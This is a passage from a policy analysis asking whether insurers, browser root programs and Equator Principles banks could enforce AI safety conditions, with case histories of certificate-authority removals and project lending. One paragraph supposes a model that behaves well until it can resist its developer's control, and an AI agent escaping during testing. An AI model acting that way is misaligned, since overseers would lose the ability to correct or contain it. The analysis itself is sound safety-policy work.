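The largest property and liability policies, which insure airlines and nuclear operators, pay out a few billion dollars at most. Some companies hold several policies, and Trout estimates that no company's total cover exceeds about $20 billion. This estimate is rough, but the true figure would have to be three times as high for an insurer to break even on the precaution.

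The insurer and the developer could share the cost of the precaution, but it would still be too expensive. The developer loses its own $20 billion in a $200 billion accident, so together they have $40 billion at stake, and the precaution would save them an average of $0.2 billion a year. To make it worthwhile, they would need $40 billion of cover on top of the developer's assets, twice Trout's limit. An insurer that charged far more than the expected loss could also make it worthwhile, but only if it gave an unusually large discount for the precaution.

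Insurance would still make the developer in the example willing to spend more on safety. Without it, the developer would spend up to $0.1 billion a year to halve the risk. With $20 billion of cover and an insurer that can see the precaution, it would spend up to $0.2 billion, while society should be willing to spend up to $1 billion. Insurance would therefore secure some cheap precautions that the developer would otherwise skip, but not most of the expensive ones.

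### Why the catastrophic tail resists insurance

Insurers avoid the catastrophic tail, meaning rare, very large losses, for several reasons. The first is limited capacity, which is the most that insurers together are willing and able to pay out on a risk, and which depends on their capital. All US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion. A $200 billion claim would use up 18% of that surplus, which also has to back their policies on storms, fires and car crashes. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% probability. An insurer with $60 billion of cover on a risk with a 1% yearly chance would therefore need capital for nearly the whole amount, and at a fair price it would collect only $0.6 billion a year in premiums.

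Insurers normally need much less capital than this because they pool separate risks. If 1,000 houses each have a 1% chance of burning down in a year, the insurer can expect about ten fires and will rarely see more than 20. Pooling does not spread correlated losses, where a single cause hits many policyholders at once. If all 1,000 houses would burn in the same event, the insurer pays nothing in most years and then has to replace every house. In frontier AI, insurers have only a handful of developers to pool, and thousands of businesses may rely on the same model and suffer from the same flaw on the same day.

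Trout accepts that pooling does little for such risks. He sees an advantage in this, because an insurer that cannot rely on pooling has to study the danger, monitor the policyholder and demand safeguards. But that applies to an insurer that has already sold the policy, and it is easier not to sell it. Trout reports that insurers are already "balking" at covering OpenAI's and Anthropic's multibillion-dollar lawsuits, which concern much smaller harms.

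Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from. Trout replies that every new risk lacks a history, and that testing an AI system for weaknesses is cheap. Experience with other risks suggests that insurers can cope with uncertainty as long as they know a danger exists. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the September 11, 2001 attacks, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. After paying out $32.5 billion, they excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

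Tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but not how often it will cause a disaster. Nobody can say with confidence whether the yearly chance of a disaster is closer to 1% or 0.1%, but the fair annual premium for $20 billion of cover is $200 million in the first case and $20 million in the second.

Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. These exclusions cover much of what people fear from advanced AI. An insurer that would owe nothing if an AI system shut down a power grid has no financial reason to demand precautions against such a shutdown.

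Finally, some losses would be too large for anyone to pay. An insurer is itself judgment-proof against losses beyond its capital, so it has no more reason than the developer to worry about them. A catastrophe that destroyed the financial system would probably bankrupt insurers too, and after human extinction there would be no one left to make a claim. Trout agrees that no commercial insurer could cover that risk.

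### Would preventing smaller disasters prevent the largest?

Trout argues that insurers could still help with the uninsurable risks. He expects measures against smaller catastrophes to also reduce the risk of existential ones, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

This works if the two accidents have the same cause and the precaution removes it. Suppose a precaution costs $0.05 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 4% to 2%. An insurer covering the whole accident would save $0.2 billion a year in expected claims, so it would want the precaution. If the same flaw could also cause the $200 billion accident, the precaution might halve that risk too. The public would then gain another $1 billion a year, even though the insurer had no need to consider that benefit. Better monitoring of AI agents during tests could plausibly work this way, because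 an escaped agent might do either limited or enormous damage.

However, a correlation between small and large accidents is not enough. A growing town has more kitchen fires and more property at risk of flooding, but smoke alarms do not prevent flood damage. Similarly, small and large AI accidents might both become more likely as models improve, yet still need different precautions.

Trout's argument is weakest for kinds of failure that do not first occur on a smaller scale. For example, a model might behave well until it is capable enough to resist its developer's control. It would cause no claims until then, so an insurer might lower the premium, and the developer could afford to deploy the model more widely. Trout does not expect insurers to pay for speculative research into new and safer ways of building AI if it has no bearing on their customers' existing products. He also does not estimate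 how much the causes of insurable and uninsurable disasters overlap, so an insurer's safety conditions cannot be counted on to address both.

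## Case history of browser makers and certificate authorities

Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft make competing web browsers, but for more than a decade they have held certificate authorities to similar security rules, mostly without being legally required to. They check whether an authority follows published rules, and they stop accepting its certificates if it fails too badly or too often. Unlike insurers, they don't have to put a price on a rare disaster.

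### What a certificate authority does

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the site belongs to the bank and not to someone intercepting the connection. The site presents a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A certificate authority issues these files after checking that the applicant controls the name, and signs each one with its private key, a secret number. Anyone can verify the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it.

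A certificate authority's root certificate signs intermediate certificates, which sign the certificates of individual websites. Each browser relies on a list of trusted roots, called the root store. It follows the signatures from a website's certificate upwards until it reaches a root on that list, as the hosting company ITLDC explains in *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run a root program to decide which authorities to include.

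The lists contain several dozen authorities, and any one of them can vouch for any website, according to Hindustan Times' *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security*. A bank therefore gains little protection by choosing a careful authority, because an attacker can use a false certificate from a careless one.

If a browser maker removes a certificate authority's root, visitors to sites that use the authority's certificates see a full-page warning. Few sites will pay for a certificate that drives visitors away, so removal usually ends the authority's business in website certificates. The Dutch authority DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of its removal. Symantec and Entrust sold their certificate businesses to competitors. The Indian company eMudhra withdrew from the market in October 2026 but survived because website certificates brought in only about 1%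 of its revenue, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra exits SSL/TLS certificate business following cryptographic failure*.

### From rulebook to removal

The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the basic rules. Its Baseline Requirements cover how an authority verifies applicants, what its certificates contain, and how it manages its keys and secures its operations, according to AppViewX's *How Does Google Chrome Make The Decision To Distrust A Certificate Authority*. An authority that discovers it has issued certificates in breach of its own policy must revoke them within five days.

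Certificate authorities and browser makers vote on the requirements, but each root program can add its own conditions. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate to about a year. Apple imposed the limit anyway in 2020, and other browser makers followed. Google later gave authorities until June 2026 to remove one permission from website certificates. HARICA, a Greek authority that supplies universities, wrote Google's rule into its own policy but then broke it and had to revoke the faulty certificates, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *HARICA* (2026).

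Each year an outside auditor examines every authority. The authority pays for the audit, a weakness that credit ratings share, and audits have missed very serious faults. In April 2025 the authority eMudhra made eight private keys smaller than 256, including the number 4, when it should have used random numbers more than 100 digits long. iTnews reported in *eMudhra fiasco widens* that the resulting certificates passed two yearly audits. eMudhra said the Baseline Requirements did not oblige it to test the strength of its keys.

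Public logs make up for some of the audits' weakness. Under certificate transparency, an authority submits each website certificate to a log that anyone can search, and the log returns a signed timestamp. Browsers now require this timestamp, as Root.cz notes in *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují*. An attacker with a stolen key must either publish a false certificate where the site's owner can find it or use one that browsers reject.

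The logs help only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare conceded in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it should have caught them earlier.

An authority that breaks the rules must publish an incident report, usually on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, and answer questions about it. Competitors also take part in this process. In June 2025, the authority Sectigo noticed that signatures on some of eMudhra's lists of revoked certificates failed verification. eMudhra missed Sectigo's first email, which had been quarantined, according to Mozilla Bugzilla (2025). eMudhra later reported publicly that it had signed the lists with the wrong key configuration,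 but the weak keys went unnoticed for another 16 months.

Browser makers can also remove an authority gradually, by rejecting certificates it issues after a cut-off date and accepting older ones until they expire. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued from Entrust's roots after 11 November 2024. Certificates could then last up to 398 days, so one issued on the final day could work until December 2025. Entrust could no longer sell new certificates from those roots for use in Chrome, but existing customers had time to move. Chrome takes the date from a public certificate log's timestamp, so an authority can't evade the cut-off by backdating certificates.

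### The main cases

| Authority | Main fault | Speed of the response |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Break-in and at least 531 false certificates | Removal within days of public discovery |
| CNNIC, 2015 | Gave signing power to an unfit company | Decision in under two weeks |
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | False issue dates and a hidden takeover | First cut-off after about two months |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | Improper certificates and unsupervised partners | Full removal after 21 months |
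| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated breaches over six years | Four and a half months' notice |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Repeated breaches and broken promises to improve | Two months' notice |
| eMudhra, 2026 | Eight guessable private keys | First block in three hours, first root removal in three days |

The certificate authority DigiNotar noticed a break-in in July 2011 but did not disclose it. A user in Iran found a false certificate for Google in late August, and the browser makers acted almost immediately. In a later case, CNNIC, which runs China's internet domain registry, gave an intermediate certificate to the company MCS Holdings. MCS put it in a proxy server that then issued certificates for domains MCS did not control, according to eWeek's *Google Blocks Bogus Digital Certificates for Several Web Domain*. Google had no indication of abuse but removed CNNIC because CNNIC had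 delegated its authority to an organisation "not fit to hold it" (Google, 2015).

WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, backdated certificates to get around a ban on obsolete cryptography and concealed its purchase of StartCom, an Israeli authority. Mozilla acted against both in October 2016, and Chrome had followed by March 2017, according to The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm*.

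Symantec's removal began with a public message in January 2017 about questionable certificates. An investigation found that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about those organisations' security weaknesses. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes this as part of a pattern that included an incident in 2015. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert rather than build new infrastructure.

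Entrust, by contrast, had no single disaster. Google cited years of compliance failures and unmet commitments when it decided to stop trusting the company's certificates. Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that the events behind the decision had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. Google gave much the same reasons in May 2025 for removing Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

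The eMudhra case was an emergency. A researcher reported the weak keys on 17 October 2026 at 20:06 UTC, and Mozilla had blocked the affected certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Mozilla also removed the root that had signed them.

Google initially kept eMudhra's other root in Chrome while it asked how the company handled its keys, but the answers did not satisfy it. In *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026), Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued from that root after 16 November. Mozilla chose the same cut-off, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026), while Microsoft scheduled full removal for that day. Apple chose 30 November.

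### Whether size buys leniency

Symantec is the best test of whether browser makers treat large authorities more leniently. Its brands supplied more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015, by Google's count, far more than any other authority in the table. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, Google's first proposal, in March 2017, would have lowered the maximum age of Symantec certificates with each new version of Chrome, from 33 months in June 2017 to 27 months in August. Under the final plan, Chrome began rejecting the oldest certificates only in April 2018. Google acknowledged that this was "significantly later" than its own original date of August 2017 and Mozilla's proposed date of late 2017.

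Chunghwa and Netlock got only two months' notice, but a gentler method that Google had developed since the Symantec case partly made up for this. Their customers could keep using existing certificates until they expired, whereas many of Symantec's customers had to replace theirs early.

Symantec's size appears to have given it more time without saving its certificate business. The delay also protected the websites that depended on Symantec, and there is no way to tell how much of the delay Google granted for their sake. Suddenly blocking a large share of secure websites would have hurt Google's own users as well.

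It is less clear that browser makers could remove one of today's largest authorities. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, is now the largest. In May 2026 it found that some of its intermediate certificates lacked a required field, and it revoked and reissued them, according to its *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). The fault was minor, so Let's Encrypt's continued place in the root stores does not show that browser makers favoured it.

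DigiCert had a more serious problem in April 2026, when an attacker posing as a customer compromised one of its computers. DigiCert believed it had contained the attack until an outsider supplied evidence that it hadn't, according to Borecraft (2026), a little-known site that summarises the incident report. DigiCert still expects Chrome to accept two of its roots after September 2027, when Google will limit every authority to two. Continuing to accept them may be right, because one breach is different from six years of failures. But removing DigiCert would also be very disruptive, as the company presumably knows.

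### Why rival browser makers held to similar rules

A certificate authority needs the approval of every major browser. In Taiwan, Chrome has 72% of the market, according to the Control Yuan, the government's watchdog, so a certificate that works only in other browsers is almost useless. The strictest large browser therefore sets the standard for everyone, and a rejected authority can't make up for the loss by winning approval from a more lenient one. But an AI developer may need only one willing cloud provider, so the most lenient provider may set the standard.

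Browser makers also lose little by refusing to trust an authority. Authorities don't pay for a place in the root stores, so a browser maker loses no revenue by removing an authority. It risks annoying users, though, who may blame the browser for the warnings and try another. Similar deadlines across browsers reduce that risk. Chrome's cut-off for Entrust was 11 November 2024, Apple's 15 November and Mozilla's 30 November. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* attributes the Symantec decision to a consensus among browser makers.

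Outsiders can verify many of the faults themselves. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that the security researcher Scott Helme used his laptop to recover the keys from public certificates in less than a second, so nobody had to rely on Mozilla's account. A browser maker that ignored such a fault would find it hard to defend its decision.

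Finally, websites can switch authorities fairly easily. Certificates follow a common standard, some authorities issue them for free, and software can renew them automatically. Taiwan began putting second certificates on government websites in March 2025, before Google announced its decision on Chunghwa, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The Government had Proactively Deploys Dual Certificate Mechanism*. The Control Yuan nevertheless criticised the ministry's handling of the risk, which affected thousands of public websites.

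Enforcement does disrupt some customers. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) records that after the action against eMudhra, users told Mozilla that two Indian government websites would not load in Firefox. El Balad's *أجهزة Apple قد توقف دعم مواقع تستخدم شهادات emSign اليوم الإثنين* (2026) reports that many American customers were still moving to other authorities shortly before Apple's deadline, and that Cornell and Stanford published warnings about the change.

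### Objections to the browser makers' power

Google runs its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services, so it judges its competitors. Apple and Microsoft also operate authorities. This is a conflict of interest, but there is little sign that it explains the browser makers' decisions in the main cases. The faults were public, and Mozilla, which runs no authority, usually came to similar conclusions. DigiCert, not Google, bought Symantec's certificate business, and Sectigo bought Entrust's. However, Mozilla is not fully independent of Google, which has long provided most of its income in return for search traffic.

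A broader complaint is that a few companies have too much power. *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), by the Czech academic network CESNET, describes the CA/Browser Forum as an association controlled mainly by Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. Google includes an authority if its value to Chrome users exceeds its risk, a test that leaves plenty of room for judgment. In 2022 Mozilla and Microsoft acted against the authority TrustCor because of its links to a spyware company, although there was no evidence that it had issued malicious certificates (Maruccia, *Mozilla and Microsoft distrust TrustCor certificates*).

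Browser makers can reply that an authority with suspicious owners is dangerous before it does any harm, and that they give reasons and discuss most cases in public. Organisations can also set Chrome to keep trusting a removed root certificate on their own computers. But a rejected authority cannot easily appeal to an independent tribunal.

In Europe this complaint led to legislation. The EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification covers "qualified" website certificates, which name the organisation behind a site and are issued by government-supervised authorities. Article 45 of the revised regulation, adopted in 2024, requires browser makers to recognise these certificates. Earlier drafts would also have prevented browser makers from adding their own security requirements.

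Hundreds of researchers and Mozilla objected. They feared that a government could use a certificate authority under its influence to intercept people's web traffic, and that browser makers would be unable to remove that authority. Supporters of the law did not want a few mostly American companies to decide which European authorities could do business. The final text lets browser makers take precautions when they have substantiated security concerns, but they must notify officials. If an investigation clears the certificates, the national supervisor can ask the browser maker to end its precautions. A government could make a similar request of a chipmaker that cut off a domestic AI developer.

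### What an AI supplier would have to reproduce

The European dispute shows that browser makers do worst on accountability, one of the six questions for a would-be enforcer. AI suppliers would find other parts of the arrangement harder to copy. Compute suppliers would all have to apply the same safety condition, which competition law may restrict, and each would lose revenue by refusing a developer.

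AI developers would have to produce evidence of their safety work that outsiders could check. For example, they could record each model and its audit in a public register before release, and cloud providers could refuse to run models that were missing from it. The register would reveal whether an audit had been skipped, but not whether it had been done badly. The audits would also need an agreed standard, and AI has no equivalent of the Baseline Requirements for certificate authorities.

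The cut-off by date would be easier to copy. A cloud provider could keep running a developer's existing models while refusing the developer capacity to train new ones, which would give businesses that relied on the old models time to find replacements. This would not help if the danger came from an existing model.

Browser makers also act mostly after something has gone wrong. Anyone could have recovered eMudhra's keys during the 18 months before the researcher's report, but there is no evidence that anyone misused them. A dangerous AI model could cause irreversible harm in much less time, so a supplier would need to check a developer's safety work before the model is released.

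One success shows that competing companies can enforce a common standard without a statute, but not how often such arrangements succeed, and this one attracts attention partly because it worked. It is also unclear how much the threat of removal has made authorities more careful. When Google acted against Chunghwa and Netlock, Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* described "a weary nod of recognition" at the news, since authorities kept failing in the same ways. The web can tolerate these failures because dozens of other authorities can take over a failed one's customers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI supplier would depend much more on its threat working without being carried out.

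## Case history of environmental conditions in project loans

Since 2003, many large banks have attached the same environmental and social conditions to loans for dams, mines, pipelines and power stations under a voluntary agreement called the Equator Principles. They do this even though a bank that rejects a borrower gives up fees and interest that a competitor may collect instead, whereas browser makers give up no revenue when they reject a certificate authority.

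### The power of a lender before it pays

In project finance, banks lend to a company that exists only to build and run one project. The loan is usually non-recourse, so the banks can claim the project's income and assets but not its owners' other property. Because they may lose their money if the project fails, they examine it closely before lending. Several banks usually share a large loan. *Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier, 2019) explains that the lead arrangers investigate the project, negotiate the contract and monitor construction, while the other banks only put up money.

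Suppose a dam costs $1 billion and its owners want to borrow $700 million. If the banks refuse before lending anything, they lose perhaps $10 million in expected profit, but the owners can't build the dam. This gives the banks a lot of power to set conditions.

The banks' threat to stop paying is much weaker once they have paid out $400 million. If the owners break a condition and the banks stop paying, the half-built dam might sell for $100 million, so the banks would lose $300 million. If they pay the remaining $300 million, the finished dam can earn enough to repay the whole loan. They will probably keep paying unless the breach threatens the dam itself, and the owners know it. After the dam opens, the owners may be able to pay off the loan by borrowing from a lender that sets no conditions.

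### What the banks agreed to

Citi drafted the Equator Principles after the Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, repeatedly criticised American banks, according to *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues. The scheme had ten founding members, according to *The Equator Principles* (2016), a research paper for a United Nations inquiry. They launched it in Washington in 2003. *Banking on Sustainability* describes it as the banks' first uniform set of environmental and social standards for project finance. The founders modelled it on the standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies.

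Under the current text, Equator Principles (2020), members promise not to finance projects that fail to comply. The promise covers project finance for any project costing $10 million or more. It also covers some company loans of at least $50 million, if most of the money goes to a single project. The bank sorts each project into one of three categories:

- Category A projects could do serious harm that is diverse, irreversible or unprecedented.
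- Category B projects could do limited harm, mostly at one site and largely reversible.
- Category C projects do little or no harm.

For a Category A project, the borrower has to study the likely harm, consult the people affected and write a plan to limit the harm. An independent consultant then reviews this work for the bank. If the project falls short of the standards, the borrower and the bank agree on an action plan to close the gaps. The riskier projects in Category B get similar treatment. A bank that wants the business therefore has a reason to put a project in a lower category than its risks warrant.

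The bank writes these plans into the loan contract as covenants, which are promises that give the lender certain rights if the borrower breaks them. The borrower must report on its compliance at least once a year, and independent experts monitor high-risk projects for the life of the loan.

If the borrower breaks a covenant, the bank first works with it on a remedy and agrees on a grace period. If the borrower still fails to comply, the Principles let the bank decide whether to declare a default, which typically allows it to demand early repayment. In the dam example, the bank would have a strong reason to extend the grace period instead.

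### The Dakota Access Pipeline

Member banks helped to finance the Dakota Access Pipeline, which carries crude oil from North Dakota to Illinois and became the scheme's best-known controversy. The pipeline crosses under the Missouri River just north of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The tribe feared that a leak would pollute its water supply and said the government had not consulted it properly. Thousands of people joined protest camps near the crossing in 2016. The pipeline began carrying oil commercially in 2017.

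The banks could lend without breaking their own rules because the Principles treated rich countries differently. Projects in most of the world had to meet the IFC's standards, but those in a "designated country" with strong laws and institutions, such as the United States, only had to comply with national law. The tribe complained that American officials had approved the pipeline without adequate consultation, and a rule that relied on those officials' approval could do little about that.

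BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) reports that in 2017 the campaign group and its allies began demanding that Equator Principles members stop financing new fossil fuel projects and protect Indigenous rights. By then the banks had already committed to the pipeline loan. A bank that regretted lending could try to sell its share of the loan, but the pipeline project would still have the money.

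The campaign helped bring about a revision, which took effect for all members in October 2020. HSF Kramer's *Adoption of Equator Principles 4* (2019) lists the main changes: a wider range of loans, new requirements in designated countries, climate assessments and stronger rules on human rights. Milbank's *The New Equator Principles* (2020) notes that projects in the United States can now be held to the IFC's standards as well as American law.

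Under the revised rules, a qualified independent consultant must evaluate the consultation with Indigenous peoples if a project affects, for example, land they traditionally own or use. Consent does not require unanimity. If it is unclear whether a community has consented, the bank decides whether to accept the shortfall as a "justified deviation". If these rules had applied to the Dakota Access Pipeline, the banks might have received a critical report but could still have lent the money. The Law Gazette reported that Johan Frijns, BankTrack's director, called the new text "hardly distinguishable" from the 2013 version.

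### Who checks the banks

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a bank has applied the Principles. Members publish yearly totals of the projects they finance, but they need the borrower's consent to name a project. The scheme's office does not verify these reports or the banks' compliance, according to Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*. The office has the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and charges each member £7,500 a year, according to Equator Principles' *Our Strategy*. Members do undergo an independent review of their procedures, based on a sample.

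In 2020 BankTrack looked for evidence of public consultation and complaints procedures at 37 member-financed projects in high-risk sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower. It found no evidence of at least one of these at 24 projects, including 16 where it found neither. BankTrack is a campaign group, and it surveyed projects that were likely to have problems, without a comparison group. Some projects may also have had procedures that it could not find. But banks that had checked for these procedures should have been able to point to them.

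BankTrack wants banks expelled from the Equator Principles if they repeatedly fail to show that they comply. It has also asked for a central body to hear complaints from people living near projects. The banks promised in 2019 to consider such a body, but their chair has since ruled it out. The Equator Principles have nothing comparable to the public bug tracker where certificate authorities have to explain their failures and competitors can question them.

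### Why banks join

Contreras and colleagues studied 761 lead arrangers of 3,845 project loans made between 2003 and 2014. Sixty of these banks, about 8%, joined the scheme. For each pair of banks that had worked together, the researchers used a survival model to estimate how a bank's chance of joining over time depended on its circumstances. They expected members to press their most frequent lending partners to join, because a partner that joined would share the work of checking projects.

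The results support this. After twelve years, the estimated adoption rate was 55% for banks under strong pressure of this kind and 40% for banks under weak pressure. Both figures are far above 8%, probably because the study counts pairs of banks, and busy lenders appear in many pairs. The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of pressure from that of similarity. Banks with similar clients tend to lend together, and may join for the same reasons without influencing each other.

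However, banks that did much of their lending with a single member were less likely to join. Their estimated rate of joining was about 30%, compared with 65% for banks that did little of it. Contreras and colleagues suggest that such banks learn to meet the standards in joint loans but prefer to stay free to ignore them in other loans. This explanation is uncertain, because the pattern was much the same when the partner was not a member.

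Public criticism also had an effect. A bank with an average market share was 67% more likely to join after BankTrack listed one of its projects as a "dodgy deal". The effect was weaker for larger banks, which may have had less need to improve their reputation and more business to lose. The rate of joining did not increase over time. Fourteen of the sixty banks joined in 2003, but only one joined in 2014.

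Because banks choose whether to join, simply comparing members with other banks could make the scheme look better or worse than it is. Scholtens and Dam (2007), in *Banking on the equator*, found that members were significantly larger and had different social, ethical and environmental policies. If the more careful banks join, their loans may look cleaner even if the Principles change nothing. But banks also join after public criticism, which could make members look worse. In Contreras and colleagues' data, members had financed a controversial project in the previous year in 42% of pairings, compared with 19% for non-members.

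### Whether loans and projects change

Amiram and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by comparing the change in each bank's loans after it joined with the change at banks that joined later or never. They examined 17,643 loans to American companies between 2001 and 2007, a period in which Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan joined at different dates. They matched the loans by the borrower's industry and credit rating and by the year of the loan.

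After a bank joined, the interest margin on its loans fell by about 0.45 percentage points relative to the comparison group, from an average of 2.13. In the 1,340 contracts whose terms the researchers could examine, environmental covenants became 19 percentage points more likely. Loans with such covenants also became more likely to end early or be renegotiated. Amiram and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks enforced the covenants, although the researchers inferred the breaches rather than observing them.

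However, cleaner companies may have sought out these banks. When the researchers compared loans to the same borrower, the margin fell by less, about 0.2 percentage points, and the result was only weakly significant. Among companies that borrowed from the same bank before and after it joined, the margin fell by 0.35 points.

In a sample of 3,042 loans, borrowers' emissions scores rose by eight points on a 100-point scale, but the study does not repeat the same-borrower check for this result. The score also measures a company's commitment to reducing emissions, so a new policy might raise it before pollution falls.

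These were mostly ordinary company loans, which the Principles did not cover. The study therefore suggests that banks applied habits from project finance to their other lending. *Does it pay to be Green?* (Power and Tandja-M., 2025) examined international project loans and also found that borrowers from member banks paid lower interest margins. The lower margins may be a reward for lower risk, or borrowers with safer projects may have been more willing to accept the conditions. If the conditions do lower margins, borrowers gain by accepting them and banks have less need to threaten to refuse a loan.

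*Carbon Emissions and the Bank Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2026) better separates the bank's choice from the borrower's. It studies banks' broader climate commitments, using a worldwide sample of companies and their existing loans. High-emission companies that had borrowed from committed banks later received less bank credit. Comparisons of loans to the same company at the same time suggest that this happened because the banks held back, not because the companies wanted less money. Climate commitments can therefore affect lending, but this result does not show that the Equator Principles do.

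None of this measures how much harm the Equator Principles prevent. In 2019 Contreras and colleagues knew of no study that had established whether or how much the scheme had advanced sustainable development. A good test would compare actual damage at similar projects financed with and without member banks. Researchers can measure some kinds of damage remotely, as Ray (2018) did by using satellite images to study deforestation around infrastructure projects in the Andes.

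### The American banks leave

By early March 2024, all four banks in the study by Amiram and colleagues had left the Equator Principles, including Citi, which had drafted them. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) collected the banks' explanations in *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BofA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*.

| Bank | Stated reason for leaving | What it promised to keep |
|---|---|---|
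| Citi | The scheme's restructuring | Its commitment to best practice in assessing risks |
| Wells Fargo | The scheme's restructuring | Consideration of the Principles where it sees fit |
| JPMorgan | It has its own experts and procedures | Standards in line with the Principles |
| Bank of America | No specific reason, but it stressed independent decisions | The Principles' objectives in its risk policy |

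According to *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* (Saldinger, 2024), the banks left after changes to the scheme's governance and membership rules. The association behind the Principles also ceased to exist as a legal entity that year.

Political pressure probably mattered too. Republican politicians had suggested that banks might break antitrust law by taking part in environmental initiatives, and they made the same charge against net-zero alliances of banks and insurers. JPMorgan's spokesperson said the bank was "never bound by third-party dictates or approvals". The four banks left even though the Principles already addressed antitrust concerns by instructing members to decide independently whether to lend and on what terms, and not to share competitively sensitive information.

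The banks that left may well have kept most of their procedures, since they had already paid for the staff and training. But they are no longer bound by a member's public promise not to lend to non-compliant projects, and they can relax their own policies without having to withdraw from the Principles. Wells Fargo still promises to consider the Principles where it sees fit, but almost no loan would break that promise.

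Membership fell from 138 to 126 by June 2026, and the Nordic bank Nordea left that April. But Germany's Commerzbank and Turkey's Garanti BBVA joined in 2025, and Sweden's export credit agency joined in September 2026, according to the scheme's announcements.

### Lenders outside the scheme

Borrowers could always turn to lenders outside the scheme. Before it existed, the World Bank withdrew from China's Three Gorges Dam because of the threat to nature, and large international private banks financed the dam instead. In Contreras and colleagues' sample, 701 of the 761 lead arrangers had not joined by 2014. Members tended to be larger and took part in about twice as many project finance partnerships as non-members, so this count overstates borrowers' alternatives.

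A member has to apply the Principles even when it lends alongside banks that have not joined. One member can therefore bring the conditions to a whole loan, including money from banks that would not have asked for them, but only if the borrower needs a member among its lenders.

Suppose non-members are willing to lend up to $300 million for the $700 million dam. The owners still need $400 million from members, so they have to accept the members' conditions. If several large banks leave the scheme and drop its conditions, non-members may be able to lend the full $700 million. The dam can then go ahead even if the remaining members refuse to lend. A bank that leaves therefore weakens the other members' leverage as well as ending its own promise.

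### Funding a project and funding a company

Once a project lender has paid the last instalment, it has no more money to withhold. But AI developers raise money repeatedly, so their funders can set conditions each time and check whether the developer met the earlier ones before paying again.

But an established company also has more ways to avoid a lender's environmental conditions. A mining company, for example, may be able to use profits from its existing mines, sell shares or take out a general-purpose loan to pay for a new one. A new company formed to build a single dam usually has none of these options. General-purpose company loans fall outside the Equator Principles unless they finance a project, according to Clifford Chance's *Equator Principles IV Finalised* (2019).

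Earlier funding can also make a funder less willing to refuse more money, as with the half-built dam. An investor with $5 billion in a company that is about to run out of cash may lose most of that money if it refuses to invest another $1 billion. The investor can refuse more easily if the company would survive, but then the company also needs the new money less.

Project lending already reaches the AI industry through data centres. In June 2026 the Equator Principles scheme published guidance for data-centre projects (Equator Principles, 2026). The Principles cover a project's effects on people and the environment, not the safety of AI models that developers train there. A bank could add its own safety condition, but the borrower would be the company that owns the data centre. A developer that only rented space there would be bound only if its lease repeated the condition. The bank would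 also have the most power before construction began, when it might not yet know which models developers would train there.

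## Case history of insurers in boilers, nuclear power and cyber security

An insurer can drop a client that breaks its conditions more easily than a bank can. It usually sells cover for a year at a time and can refuse to renew it, whereas a bank that has paid out half a loan may have to keep lending. Insurers have had this power over the owners of steam boilers since the 1850s, over nuclear operators since 1957 and over companies insured against cyber attacks for more than two decades. Boilers and reactors became much safer, but in both cases other things changed besides insurance.

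### Steam boilers in Britain

Factory boilers became dangerous in the early nineteenth century, when engineers raised the pressure from under 10 pounds per square inch to more than 30. Untrained operators sometimes put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure further. Recorded explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*.

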